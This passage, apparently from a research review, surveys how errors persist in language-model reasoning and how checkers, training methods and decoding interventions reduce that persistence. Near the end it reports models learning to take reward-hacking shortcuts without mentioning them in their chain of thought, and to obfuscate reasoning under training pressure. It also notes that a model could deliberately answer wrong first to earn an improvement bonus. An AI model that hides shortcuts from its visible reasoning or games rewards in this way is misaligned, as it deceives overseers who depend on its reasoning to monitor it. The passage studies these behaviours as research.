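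Weak retrieval can make checking harmful. In the example with 40 claims, suppose a search finds nothing about one in five of the true claims. A checker that treats missing evidence as an error would wrongly flag seven true claims, which is more than the number of false claims. A search can also return a page about a similar but different subject, as it did when the tool in *When the Chain Breaks* flagged 18 steps in a row. An "unknown" verdict would have been safer in both cases, as long as the model didn't treat it as confirmation.

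In *KG-Reasoner*, Wang and Yu (2026) trained a model to look up facts in a knowledge graph while it reasons. A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between entities such as people and places. When the model classifies a retrieved entity as a dead end, the retrieval tool goes back to the previous entity and returns another. The tool goes back only when the model does this, so if the model accepts a wrong entity, the reasoning continues from there.

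*SAFE* (2026), unrelated to the Lean system of the same name, gives this decision to a second model, which compares each new step with supplied passages. If the second model finds an error, it explains the error and suggests a correction, and the first model revises the step before continuing. This prevents later steps from using the false claim, as long as the passages contain the relevant evidence and the second model reads them correctly.

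### A second model as the judge

Language models can judge claims that no program can test. A model trained to score individual steps is called a process reward model, and developers also use its scores as rewards in training. An ordinary language model can also score steps when prompted to. The judge in *PRISM* scores each step +1 if it is right and useful, 0 if it is right but trivial, and −1 if it is wrong or depends on a wrong step.

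Scores like these can penalise a model for correcting its mistakes. Under *PRISM*'s instructions, an answer earns +1 only if every step does. If a model makes a mistake and then correctly redoes the affected steps, the trace still contains a step scored −1, so the answer can't earn +1. A judge meant to reduce the persistence of hallucinations should instead check whether the final argument still relies on the mistake.

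When Zhong and colleagues replaced VeryTrace's mechanical checks with a model's judgment, accuracy fell by 7 points on AIME and the medium route-planning tasks, and by 5 points on the large ones. It rose by 1 point on the smallest route-planning tasks. The change made little difference on the family stories, where only 2.8% of the step checks were done by calculation.

Bhat and colleagues had the reasoning model write a full solution, criticise it in a separate call, and revise it, for up to four rounds. On the map problems, accuracy was 73.9%, compared with 74.7% for an ordinary attempt and 84.7% for a single run with code checking the reasoning as the model wrote. One likely reason self-criticism didn't help is that the critic misread the map in the same way as the original solution. The critic also had to wait for the solution to be complete, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of shared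 mistakes.

A critic from the same model can still be useful. On the family stories, the reasoning model's accuracy nearly doubled when it wrote and answered its own questions about a draft. Asking about one claim at a time may have helped, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment on snowballing.

### Three ways for a check to fail

Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Constraint-Anchored Reasoning Traces*, trained visual question-answering models to insert short, testable claims into their reasoning, such as that the picture contains three red objects. An object detector and a small trained classifier compare each claim with the image, and a logic program checks for contradictions with earlier claims. If a claim fails, the system deletes everything after the last accepted claim and lets the model try again, up to three times. The paper also estimates how often checking fails for each of several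 reasons.

Checking can fail in three ways, which the remainder problem also illustrates:

- The checker accepts a false claim. In the remainder problem, it passes 1024 mod 33 = 29.
- The error doesn't make any later checked claim false. This could happen if the model miscopied 1047 as 1074.
- The checker catches the error but the model fails to recover. It might write 29 again or make a new mistake.

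On GQA, a set of questions about photographs, Cheng, Dai and Sun estimated that the checker accepted a false claim 7% of the time (δ) and that an error made a given later claim false 72% of the time (γ). After the checker caught an error, all the later steps were still wrong 12% of the time (ε). They call the share of traces in which every step after the first error is wrong the snowball rate. If $S_0$ is this rate without checking and *K* is the number of claims checked after the error, then under their assumptions

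$$S\le\varepsilon+(S_0-\varepsilon)\,q^K,\qquad q=1-\gamma(1-\delta).$$

Here *q* is the chance that one later check misses the error. With $S_0$ at 68% and three later claims, the limit is 14%. Errors the checker never catches account for 2.5 points of this, and errors it catches but the model fails to repair account for 11.6. Better recovery would help this system much more than better detection. Halving the rate of failed recovery would lower the limit to 8.2%, while a checker that never accepted a false claim would lower it only to 13.2%.

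The measured snowball rate was also 14%, but this doesn't confirm the formula, because Cheng, Dai and Sun estimated its inputs from the same traces. The formula assumes that the checks miss errors independently of one another. When the researchers accounted for the dependence they had measured between checks, the limit rose to 27.5%.

Another experiment supports the importance of recovery more directly. A model with the same training but no checking had a snowball rate of 65%. Checks alone lowered the rate to 52%, and adding backtracking lowered it to 14%, so most of the improvement came from deleting the failed step and trying again.

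A trace can contain a correct step after the error and still end in a wrong answer, so the snowball rate is not a persistence rate. Accuracy on GQA rose by 4.6 points, from 64.8% to 69.4%, but the paper's estimates imply that such a large drop in snowballing should have raised it by about 12 points. Many traces that no longer snowballed must still have ended in a wrong answer, unless new errors or false alarms offset some of the gain.

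The checks reportedly add 10–18% to the time per question. However, in the experiment that compared versions of the system, the full version took 2.41 seconds, 32% longer than the 1.82 seconds taken by the version without checks.

### Trusting the checker too much

A checker's verdict may be false, and a model may accept it without checking the evidence. Liu and Gao (2026) tested this in *Trusting the Tool*. Eleven model configurations looked for security flaws in C and C++ functions using notes from an analysis program, some of which were deliberately false. A false assurance stated that the code contained a safety check when it didn't, and a false alarm stated that an existing safety check was missing. The model could have discovered either error by reading the function.

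False assurances did more harm than false alarms. Deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed functions with true notes, but only 64% with false assurances about the same operations. In a repeat with seven new models, four lost 13 to 19 points. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy for any configuration. For deepseek-chat, they raised accuracy on functions without the flaw from 67% to 79%, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

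The models seem to have accepted the assurances mainly because they didn't check them. In its audits, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When asked in a separate request to verify each note, it rejected 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances.

The result suggests that telling a model a claim is supported can be riskier than telling it a claim is false, although the notes in this experiment were about code, not the model's own reasoning. The checkers by Elimelech and colleagues and by Bhat and colleagues avoid this problem because they add nothing to the trace when a claim passes. Halo's summaries, by contrast, listed wrong roots under the heading "Verified Progress".

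Instructions to be more careful didn't reliably help. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points on the functions that Liu and Gao used to choose this method. On new functions, the gain was about 8 points and could have been due to chance.

A separate verification step worked better. One call checked every note against the code, and a second call did the audit with a list of the notes that the code contradicted. On new functions, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66% when the notes contained false assurances, and did not reduce it when the notes were true. In earlier trials, showing the contradicted notes had helped about twice as much as silently removing them. The method doubles the number of calls and may not work equally well for every model. For qwen-plus, accuracy rose from 78% to 84% with false assurances and fell by 5 points on flawed functions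 with true notes, but neither change was statistically significant.

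## Training models to recover from their own errors

Checks and restarts have to run every time a model answers a question, and they don't make the model better at noticing its mistakes. Training could improve that ability for all later questions. But reinforcement learning on final answers, the usual method, gives a model little practice in correcting its errors, so several groups have changed where the model's attempts begin or what they reward.

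### Why rewarding the answer teaches little about repair

In the common algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a model attempts each problem several times. Attempt *i* earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely according to how it compares with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

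If every attempt at a problem is right, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from it. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) calls a problem saturated when the model solves it almost every time. A model with a 95% success rate on a problem gets 16 out of 16 attempts right 44% of the time.

Repairs are rare on such problems because the model makes few errors. Suppose it makes an error in 50 of 1,000 attempts, and three quarters of these errors persist. Only 12 or 13 attempts then contain a successful repair. Each of them gets an $A_i$ of about 0.2, the same as each of the 950 attempts without an error. On a problem that the model solves half the time, a correct attempt would get an $A_i$ of 1.

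The reward also applies to the whole trace. In the remainder problem, a trace that gives the first residue as 12 reaches the right answer by luck, and training then makes that false line more likely. A trace that contains a mistake and then corrects it by redoing the products gets the same reward, which reinforces both the mistake and the correction. Over many attempts these effects partly cancel out, because false lines lead to wrong answers more often than true ones do. But the reward for correcting a mistake is no higher than the reward for avoiding it, and avoiding it is usually easier. This may be why reinforcement learning mostly improved first answers in the models that Kang and colleagues compared.

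### Rewarding a better second answer

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to train models directly to correct their own errors. Their method, SCoRe, has a model solve a problem, then asks it to look for mistakes and solve the problem again, without telling it whether the first answer was right. Fine-tuning on examples of successful corrections had not worked well. Models learned to leave their first answers almost unchanged, or to correct the mistakes in the examples but not their own.

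SCoRe instead uses reinforcement learning on the model's own pairs of answers. The first stage rewards right second answers while keeping the first answers close to those of the original model. Otherwise the model could simply give its best answer first and repeat it. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one, with a penalty for the reverse. These are the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH:

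| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 52.6% | 60.0% |
| Second answer right | 41.4% | 64.4% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 15.8% | 1.4% |

Before SCoRe training, the model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points from the first attempt to the second, but after training it rose by 4.4, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of those points, 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of wrong first answers that the model corrected rose from 9.7% to 14.5%, so about 85% stayed wrong. SCoRe also prompts the model to correct its answer in a separate second attempt, whereas a reasoning model has to decide for itself, in the middle of a trace, that something needs correcting.

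### Starting from a failed attempt

A model can practise repairing its reasoning if training starts from a trace that has already gone wrong. Kim and colleagues did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The model attempted each of the 7,500 MATH training problems 128 times. It solved 2,455 of them every time and failed another 2,147 between one and seven times.

For each problem in the second group, they took one wrong attempt and cut it at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length. The model continued 32 times from each cut. If $p(q,s)$ is the share of continuations of prefix *s* that solve problem *q*, the researchers kept the prefix

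$$s^{*}=\arg\min_{s}\,\lvert p(q,s)-0.5\rvert,$$

which is the one that left the model closest to an even chance. In training, the model's reasoning opens with this text and the final answer alone earns the reward. A problem that the model almost always solved now provides a useful mixture of successes and failures, and to succeed, the model has to get off a path that had led to a wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues compared this with ordinary training. The scores are averages over five sets of mathematics problems.

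| Further training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6% |
| All the MATH training problems | 40.9% |
| The 2,147 nearly solved problems, from the beginning | 40.7% |
| The same problems, from wrong prefixes | 44.5% |
| 2,147 new problems of medium difficulty | 44.0% |

The exact point at which a wrong attempt was cut mattered little. Cutting every wrong attempt halfway gave 44.3% and removed the need to test nine prefixes per problem. When Kim and colleagues added the 2,898 MATH problems that the model failed more often, the result fell to 42.3%, and they could not fully explain the drop.

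When accuracy stopped rising, they collected new failures from the improved model and trained it on those. This raised accuracy by another half point, while longer training on the old prefixes added nothing because the model had already learned to recover from those errors.

### Did the trained model recover more often?

Kim and colleagues also measured recovery directly, on problems outside the training set. They used the 131 questions from MATH500, a test set of 500 MATH problems, that each of the five models compared had got both right and wrong at least once in 32 tries. For each model and question, they took one of the model's own wrong answers, cut it at nine points between 10% and 90% of its length, and had the model continue 32 times from each resulting prefix. They repeated the test with prefixes of right answers. The table shows the share of right answers without a prefix and after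 the first 30% of an earlier attempt.

| Training | No prefix | Wrong attempt | Right attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Nearly solved problems, from the beginning | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| New medium problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Wrong prefixes chosen for an even chance | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |
| Wrong prefixes cut halfway | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.2% |

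After a wrong start, the original model failed 61.7% of the time, and the two models trained on wrong prefixes failed 53.1% and 50.4% of the time. Those two models also failed less often than the original at the other prefix lengths. The model trained on medium problems had nearly the same overall accuracy as the models trained on wrong prefixes but was worse than the original at recovering, so benchmark scores alone would not have shown the difference in recovery.

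This is good evidence that training reduced persistence, though the test has limitations. Nobody marked where the errors began, so some of the 30% prefixes may have contained no false statement yet. Each model also continued its own wrong answers. A fair test requires this, but if the retrained models tended to go wrong later in a trace, their prefixes would have been easier to continue correctly. Also testing all five models on the same prefixes would have shown how much this mattered. With one wrong attempt per question, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

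The last column of the table shows that the retrained models benefited less from a right start, which raised their accuracy by only about 12 points, compared with 20 for the original model. The difference between a right and a wrong start shrank from 32 points to 19 or 16, so training roughly halved the influence of the earlier text, whether or not it was sound. Learning to tell sound text from unsound text would be more useful. The result makes sense because every prefix in training came from a failed attempt. Cheng and colleagues saw a larger loss of this kind when they fine-tuned a model to fall back on a fresh start.

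With 30% prefixes, the method that aims for an even chance raised accuracy by 8.6 points after a wrong start and lowered it by 4.8 points after a right one. It therefore improves accuracy overall if more than about 36% of starts are wrong. The original model failed these questions half the time, so that condition held. On very easy problems the losses might outweigh the gains, although accuracy on all of MATH500 rose from 83.5% to 86.6%.

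Kim and colleagues tested one small model, and only on mathematics. Their full procedure used 3.3 billion tokens to find failures and 1.9 billion to choose prefixes. Sampling more selectively would have cut the total to about 0.75 billion. Stronger models fail such problems even less often, which makes the method more relevant to them, but finding their failures also takes more tokens.

### Borrowing errors from a weaker model

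A weaker model makes mistakes more often, so its errors are easier to collect. In *DenoiseRL*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model attempt each MATH training problem eight times, then used its wrong solutions to train Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each stronger model continues from the beginning of a wrong solution and trains only on the text it writes itself, so it doesn't learn to imitate the weaker model's mistakes.

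The length of the prefix adapts to each problem. If ρ is the share of the wrong solution that the model sees and *a* is the share of its 16 continuations that succeed, the next value is

$$\rho_{\text{new}}=\rho+0.2\,(a-0.75),$$

with ρ kept between 0 and 0.5. If all 16 continuations succeed, the model sees 5 percentage points more of the wrong solution next time. If only eight do, it sees 5 points less. Once ρ stops changing much, a new problem replaces the old one.

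In one example, the problem is to add up all possible sizes of a school with 150 to 200 students, who could be divided into six equal groups if one were absent. The weaker model's solution stated that 103 lies between 150 and 200, and ended with 193 + 199 = 392. The trained model wrote that it would re-evaluate the problem, worked out the permitted range again using only the information in the question, found nine possible sizes and gave the right total, 1,575. In another example, the prefix contained no false statements but used a slow method to solve a cubic equation. DenoiseRL thus trains models to abandon unproductive approaches as well as to correct errors.

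The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 42.2% on five benchmarks, compared with 39.6% after ordinary GRPO. The larger model scored 44.9%, compared with 43.0%. When training started from the weaker model's correct solutions, both models did worse than after ordinary GRPO, so extra text at the start doesn't help by itself. The method also worked on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, where a 7-billion-parameter model completed 88.1% of the tasks in unfamiliar rooms, compared with 79.9% after ordinary GRPO.

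These are all measures of final success. Xu and colleagues recorded the model's recovery rate during training, but that rate can't show improvement, because the formula above adjusts the prefixes to keep it near 75%. Longer prefixes at the same rate would be a sign of progress, though only on the training problems. Xu and colleagues did not compare how often the finished models recovered from the same wrong prefixes on new problems, so the main reason to think DenoiseRL reduces persistence is that it resembles Kim and colleagues' method.

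Their comparison of prefix sources came closer to measuring recovery. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model on prefixes from random text, its own wrong solutions from before training, or the weaker model's wrong solutions. In a separate run with fixed-length prefixes, they tracked how much each kind lowered accuracy during training.

| Prefix | Accuracy after training | Average harm during training | Harm in steps 1,000–1,200 |
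|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 39.6% | | |
| Random text | 40.5% | 1.9 points | 0.6 points |
| The model's own errors | 40.7% | 14.9 points | 2.2 points |
| The weaker model's errors | 42.2% | 6.9 points | 3.9 points |

The model's own errors did about twice as much harm as the weaker model's, which fits the earlier evidence that models are more easily misled by their own text. The harm from its own errors also faded faster during training, and by the end the model had largely learned to recover from them, at least on the training problems.

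Xu and colleagues conclude that a weaker model's errors are better training material than the model's own. But they took the model's own errors from a fixed copy made before training. Kim and colleagues had found that such errors become outdated as the model trains and that replacing them helps, so a fair comparison would regenerate them during training. The weaker model's errors gave better results in mathematics, but on BBEH, a set of difficult general reasoning tasks, training on the model's own errors gave 12.2%, against 10.7% for the weaker model's. Random text, which contains no reasoning to correct, accounts for about a third of the gain over ordinary GRPO.

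### Rewarding steps

Another approach is to judge the steps in a trace instead of only its answer. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that 88% of 3,000 wrong attempts began with at least one correct step. On average, the first error came after 34% of the steps. Ordinary GRPO makes all the correct steps before that error less likely.

Liu and colleagues use a process reward model to find the first error in each wrong attempt. The text before the error gets a credit of 0.5, and the rest gets zero. Suppose two of four attempts are right and the other two go wrong after 40% of their text. Ordinary training, leaving out the division by the standard deviation, gives every token of a right attempt +0.5 and every token of a wrong one −0.5. The new method counts each wrong attempt as 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the group average is 0.6. The right attempts then get +0.4, the correct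 beginnings of the wrong attempts get −0.1, and everything from the error onwards gets −0.6. For more capable models, Liu and colleagues raise the −0.1 to zero. Even when every attempt fails, the model can still learn from the correct beginnings.

For three Qwen3 models, average accuracy on eight problem sets was 1.4 to 1.9 points higher than after ordinary GRPO. Simply averaging the scores of all the steps and mixing the average into the final reward did worse than ordinary GRPO in every case.

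Liu and colleagues did not test recovery, and there is reason to expect that their penalty changes it little. The penalty makes the first error less likely, as with Method A in the earlier example, but it also applies to all the text after the error, including any attempt to fix it. If the model gives 1024 mod 33 as 29, notices the mistake, redoes the products correctly and then gets the last division wrong, the attempted repair gets the same −0.6 as the error. The model also never practises continuing from a wrong step.

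One of their results may come from giving the model more attempts, rather than from correct beginnings making recovery possible. On 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, the model failed all 32 attempts from scratch but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct part of a failed attempt. It continued 32 times from each of these beginnings, so it could have had up to 1,024 tries at a problem. If the model solves a problem 0.3% of the time, it would usually fail all 32 fresh attempts, but it would succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts about 95% of the time.

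In *The Hallucination Dilemma* (2025), Li and Ng check each reasoning step against supplied evidence during reinforcement learning and adjust the credit for its tokens accordingly. This method can penalise a false step even when the final answer is right, which an answer-only reward can't do. It reduced hallucinations and raised accuracy on the benchmarks they used, but these results don't show whether the model made fewer false statements or recovered from them better. As with *PRISM*'s step scores, a checker that judges each sentence by itself would penalise a false claim even if the model had already retracted it.

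### Recovery from bad training data

*Recovery* has a separate meaning, in which a model regains general ability after poor training. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on deliberately corrupted solutions to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They used six kinds of error, such as a wrong operation, a missing step or a random number, and placed each in either the first or the last equation. A program then recalculated the later lines so that the error carried through to the answer. In other versions, they kept the wrong reasoning but restored the right answer, or paired correct reasoning with a wrong answer. They corrupted between 10% and 100% of the solutions in each set and kept one clean set for comparison, making 361 training sets in total.

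After fine-tuning, accuracy was 43.6% with clean solutions and averaged 13.8% when every solution was spoiled. Reinforcement learning with correct final answers then raised it to about 60% in every case. The worst of the 360 spoiled sets led to a final accuracy only 1.8 percentage points below that of the clean set.

The solutions did not have to be about the test problems. Misra and colleagues fine-tuned the model on eight three-line examples of addition, all with wrong sums, and it reached 69.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 35% without fine-tuning. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly teaches the model to lay out a solution, while reinforcement learning teaches it to find one.

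None of this shows that errors persist less. The score is the share of questions the model answered correctly at least once in two tries, and it could rise from 14% to 60% simply because the model makes fewer errors. Misra and colleagues chose their six kinds of error using an earlier run, which had already included 5,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They noticed that early mistakes in that run typically carried through to the end.

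The spoiled solutions could still be useful for studying persistence, because they consistently show an error being reused. To test whether this habit remains after reinforcement learning, researchers could plant the same errors in traces from models first trained on clean solutions and models first trained on spoiled ones. The habit could remain even if both kinds of models are equally accurate on unaltered problems.

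### Longer traces and reflection for show

Training for recovery tends to make models write more. With DenoiseRL, the 4-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 1,843 tokens per response during training, compared with 974 with ordinary GRPO, and each training step took 37% longer. If the difference carries over to normal use, the ordinary model could make almost two attempts in the tokens the DenoiseRL model uses for one, so part of the 2.6-point gain may come from extra computation. Kim and colleagues ruled out a related explanation by counting the prefix towards the response length limit, which hardly changed accuracy.

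Step rewards create a different incentive to write more. Liu and colleagues had the model number its steps, and it learned to split large steps into many small ones because more of the text then counted as coming before the first error. They reduced this splitting by withholding credit from the last part of the text before the error, a stretch as long as the question.

A model may also learn to express doubt without checking anything. When every training example starts from a failed attempt, "Let's re-evaluate" is always appropriate, and rewarding the final answer reinforces both the phrase and the calculation that follows. When the reasoning is already correct, this habit wastes tokens or leads the model away from a sound argument. The smaller benefit that Kim and colleagues' models got from correct beginnings may partly reflect this habit, though nobody has examined what those models wrote.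 If training gives a bonus for improving an answer, a model can earn it by getting the first answer wrong on purpose.

Counting reflections is therefore a poor way to tell whether training worked. A better test would be to delete the expressions of doubt from successful continuations, keep the recalculations, and check whether the model still reaches the right answer.

### Errors that disappear from the text

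A reward that penalises false statements in a trace can teach a model to stop relying on them or just to stop writing them down. Google has reported a case of the second kind, although it involved shortcuts (ways to earn the reward without doing the task as intended) rather than hallucinations. Google estimated the effect of training on a model's written reasoning by analysing an existing small run that was not part of any production model (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

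| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If shortcuts increased in proportion to the signs of them, the number the model took without mentioning them roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so training on the reasoning probably caused the model to leave more of them unmentioned.

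The parallel with hallucinations is imperfect, because a model that takes a shortcut may represent it as a shortcut and so have something specific to leave out of its chain of thought, while a model that hallucinates often gives no sign of treating the claim as false. It could still avoid a penalty by writing vaguer steps or omitting the step where a checker would find the error.

This would make the persistence rate look too low, whereas incomplete summaries can make it look too high. In the earlier example, 150 of 200 errors led to wrong answers. If the trained model made the same mistakes but stopped writing down 100 of those 150 errors, an evaluator would find 100 errors, 50 of which led to wrong answers, and persistence would seem to have fallen from 75% to 50%. The model would still give 150 wrong answers, and the 100 with no visible error would be the warning sign.

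Developers can't always avoid this by leaving the reasoning out of the reward, because it can be included by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of episodes, and that this was at least its second such incident. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that, in small artificial tasks, penalising a model for mentioning something in its final output also removed it from the chain of thought, even when it was relevant to the task.

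## Adjusting token probabilities and internal activations during reasoning

Retraining changes how a model answers every later question, including those it already handled well. Developers can instead leave the weights and existing text unchanged and intervene as the model generates its next tokens. They can alter the probabilities of the candidate tokens, alter the activations that produce those probabilities, or append a word such as "Wait". In the remainder problem, the false line about 1024 would stay in the prefix, but the model might become more likely to question it.

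### Disagreement with a stronger model

Chakrabarti, who measured how one false claim leads to another in factual essays, also tested a way to interrupt the process. A stronger reference model reads the same text as the model that is writing. For each candidate token *x*, the disagreement between them is

$$\delta(x)=\log p_M(x)-\log p_O(x),$$

where $p_M$ is the writing model's probability and $p_O$ is the reference model's. A positive value means that the writing model rates the token too highly by the reference model's standard. Averaged over the tokens the writing model might pick, the squared disagreement splits into two parts:

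$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\delta]^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[\delta]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

The bias is the average disagreement. The variance is high when the disagreement depends heavily on which candidate the system happens to pick.

Suppose an essay has reached the words "She was born in", and there are three possible continuations:

| Next word | Writing model | Reference model | δ | Writing model with variance halved |
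|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 (right) | 30% | 70% | −0.85 | 15% |
| 1957 (wrong) | 30% | 5% | +1.79 | 15% |
| a (as in "a small town") | 40% | 25% | +0.47 | 70% |

The average disagreement is 0.47, so the squared bias is 0.22, while the variance is 1.04. In the Qwen3 models, the variance made up 31% of the squared disagreement at 1.7 billion parameters and 49% at 14 billion.

Chakrabarti argues that a model can't detect this variance itself. The model's uncertainty about its next token fades within about one token of the start of a false claim, but the variance lasts longer, averaging about twice its earlier level over the first ten tokens.

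The contrast is real but short-lived. In the curves fitted to the whole decline, the standard deviation settles within 10% of its earlier level, while the model's uncertainty settles 11% to 45% above its earlier level. Part of the variance also comes from the spread of the model's own log-probabilities, which can be calculated without a reference model. A model's probabilities might therefore give some warning after all. However, semantic entropy, the best detector in the earlier test on internet standards, gave scores about 30% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim.

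### Narrowing the variance

To test whether the variance helps one false claim lead to another, Chakrabarti reduced it while the model was writing:

1. Both models calculate their probabilities for the next token.
2. A program measures how much the writing model underrates the reference model's favourite token. If the gap is at least two standard deviations above its usual size, the program intervenes for two tokens, starting up to two tokens later.
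3. It replaces the writing model's probabilities with

$$q(x)=\frac{p_M(x)}{Z}\,\exp\!\big[\nu\,\delta(x)-\lambda\,(\mu-\delta(x))^2\big].$$

4. The system picks a token from these new probabilities and the model continues. Claude later checks the essay's claims by web search.

Here μ is the average disagreement, and *Z* is a constant that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The λ term makes candidates less likely the further their disagreement lies from μ, and the ν term keeps the average at μ. The program sets λ so that the variance falls to 50% or 75% of its original value.

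In the birth-year example, halving the variance makes both years half as likely and pushes the model towards the word that doesn't commit it to either. The method therefore doesn't just copy the reference model's answer. But if the wrong candidate is further from the average than the right one, it loses a larger share of its probability, so the reference model's knowledge still helps.

The table shows the share of false claims in the rest of the essay:

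| Writing model | Unchanged | Variance narrowed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.4% | 21.9% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.6% | 12.8% | 63% |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.9% | 8.8% | 60% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 60.6% | 39.4% | 35% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 54.4% | 21.6% | 60% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.7% | 11.9% | 74% |

The number of claims per essay changed by less than 10%, so the models didn't avoid errors by saying much less. Widening the variance brought little or no improvement in the four Qwen3 and OLMo models. The samples were small, at about 20 starting essays per model, and the table uses the setting that performed best for each model, which exaggerates the benefit.

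These figures also combine two possible effects, preventing new errors and weakening the influence of old ones. A second experiment tried to isolate the influence of old errors by narrowing the variance only between two consecutive false claims, and it prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. But Chakrabarti had selected cases in which the second claim was false, and some of those claims would probably have disappeared in any new continuation. In the ordinary essays that mixed true and false claims, the claim after a false one was true 40% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 50% for Qwen3-8B. Narrowing the variance prevented 50–52% of the second false claims for Qwen3-4B and 33–39% for Qwen3-8B, which is not clearly better than chance. A better control would regenerate the same passages without narrowing the variance.

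Chakrabarti describes the results as a ceiling, because the method needs a stronger model alongside to determine when and how to intervene. Anyone with such a model could have it write the answer instead. The models writing the answers had thinking switched off, so nobody yet knows whether the method works on reasoning traces. The stronger model might also trigger interventions on harmless exploratory steps.

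### Right answers after wrong traces

Some models reach a right answer even though their reasoning trace ends with a wrong one. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues studied this in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, using Qwen3-4B and three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 wrote the opening of a trace, ending with an arithmetic error, and each model continued from there.

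In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted opening contained the error 3 + 4 = 6, and the 32-billion-parameter model concluded in its reasoning that she earns $20. The solution it wrote after the reasoning used 3 + 4 = 7 and reached the right answer, $18.

On school mathematics problems with planted errors, the three distilled models corrected the error only in their final answer 55% to 77% of the time, and in the trace less than 6% of the time. Qwen3-4B corrected the error in the trace 42.7% of the time and only in its answer 20.1% of the time. Memorised answers don't explain the pattern, because it also appeared on newly written problems.

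Phan and colleagues call this a hidden ability to critique. They hid the question to test whether the models were ignoring the trace and solving the problem again, and the distilled models still recovered 41% to 67% of the time. But the trace about Janet's eggs repeated the numbers 3 and 4, so a model could redo the sum without detecting any error. Recovery was also at least as common when the researchers ended the reasoning right after the planted error, which fits the simpler explanation that the models redid the sum.

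Recovery was much rarer with the models' own errors. Phan and colleagues report it in at most 1.9% of all problems. Of the traces that reached a wrong conclusion, 0% to 11% still gave the right final answer, depending on the model and the problem set.

### Steering towards critique

Phan and colleagues then looked for a pattern in the activations that accompanied these recoveries. They used 1,000 school mathematics problems and two runs of each. One run had a planted error, a wrong trace and a right answer, and the other was correct throughout. At each layer of the network, they averaged the activations over the words of the final answer and subtracted:

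$$v=\text{average activation after a wrong trace}-\text{average activation after a right trace}.$$

They call *v* the critique vector. When they mapped it to the model's vocabulary, the closest words included "Wait", "wrongly", "Nope" and "however". To steer a model, they added α*v* to the activations at one layer as the model generated text, setting α to +1 to strengthen critique or −1 to weaken it.

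The two sets of runs differ both in whether the trace contained an error and in whether the model recovered, so the vector could partly represent the presence of an error. As a check, Phan and colleagues trained a separate classifier to distinguish recoveries from failures using only traces with a planted error. Its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.99 on school mathematics, so the activations carry information about recovery itself.

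Steering changed how well the models handled planted errors. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the school problems rose from 77% to nearly 90% with α at +1 and fell to just above 50% with α at −1. The starting error was the same in each condition, so this is fairly direct evidence about persistence. On ProcessBench, where the models looked for errors in written solutions, accuracy rose by about 2 points, though Qwen3-4B sometimes became more likely to reject a correct solution.

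On ordinary problems, the benefit was small. Accuracy on MATH500 changed by between −0.2 and +1.4 points, and the largest gain on either AIME set was two problems out of 30. The largest apparent gain on school mathematics, from 57.7% to 62.9% for Qwen3-4B, is hard to interpret because the paper also reports that the same model solved about 96% of these problems without steering. Phan and colleagues suggest that the vector mainly captures arithmetic checking, which doesn't help when a model lacks the necessary knowledge. They also suggest that adding the vector at every step can disturb correct reasoning.

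### Appending "Wait"

Adding "Wait" is a much simpler way to change the next tokens. It makes a correction a more natural continuation, but doesn't indicate whether there is an error or where it is.

Tsui placed identical errors in the user's message and the model's own reply, then appended "Wait" to the erroneous replies of the same 14 models without reasoning training. This reduced their blind spot by 89.3%, from 64.5% to about 7%, and more than doubled their accuracy. "But" and "However" helped less. The models could already correct many of these errors, but often did so only after a word like "Wait" was added.

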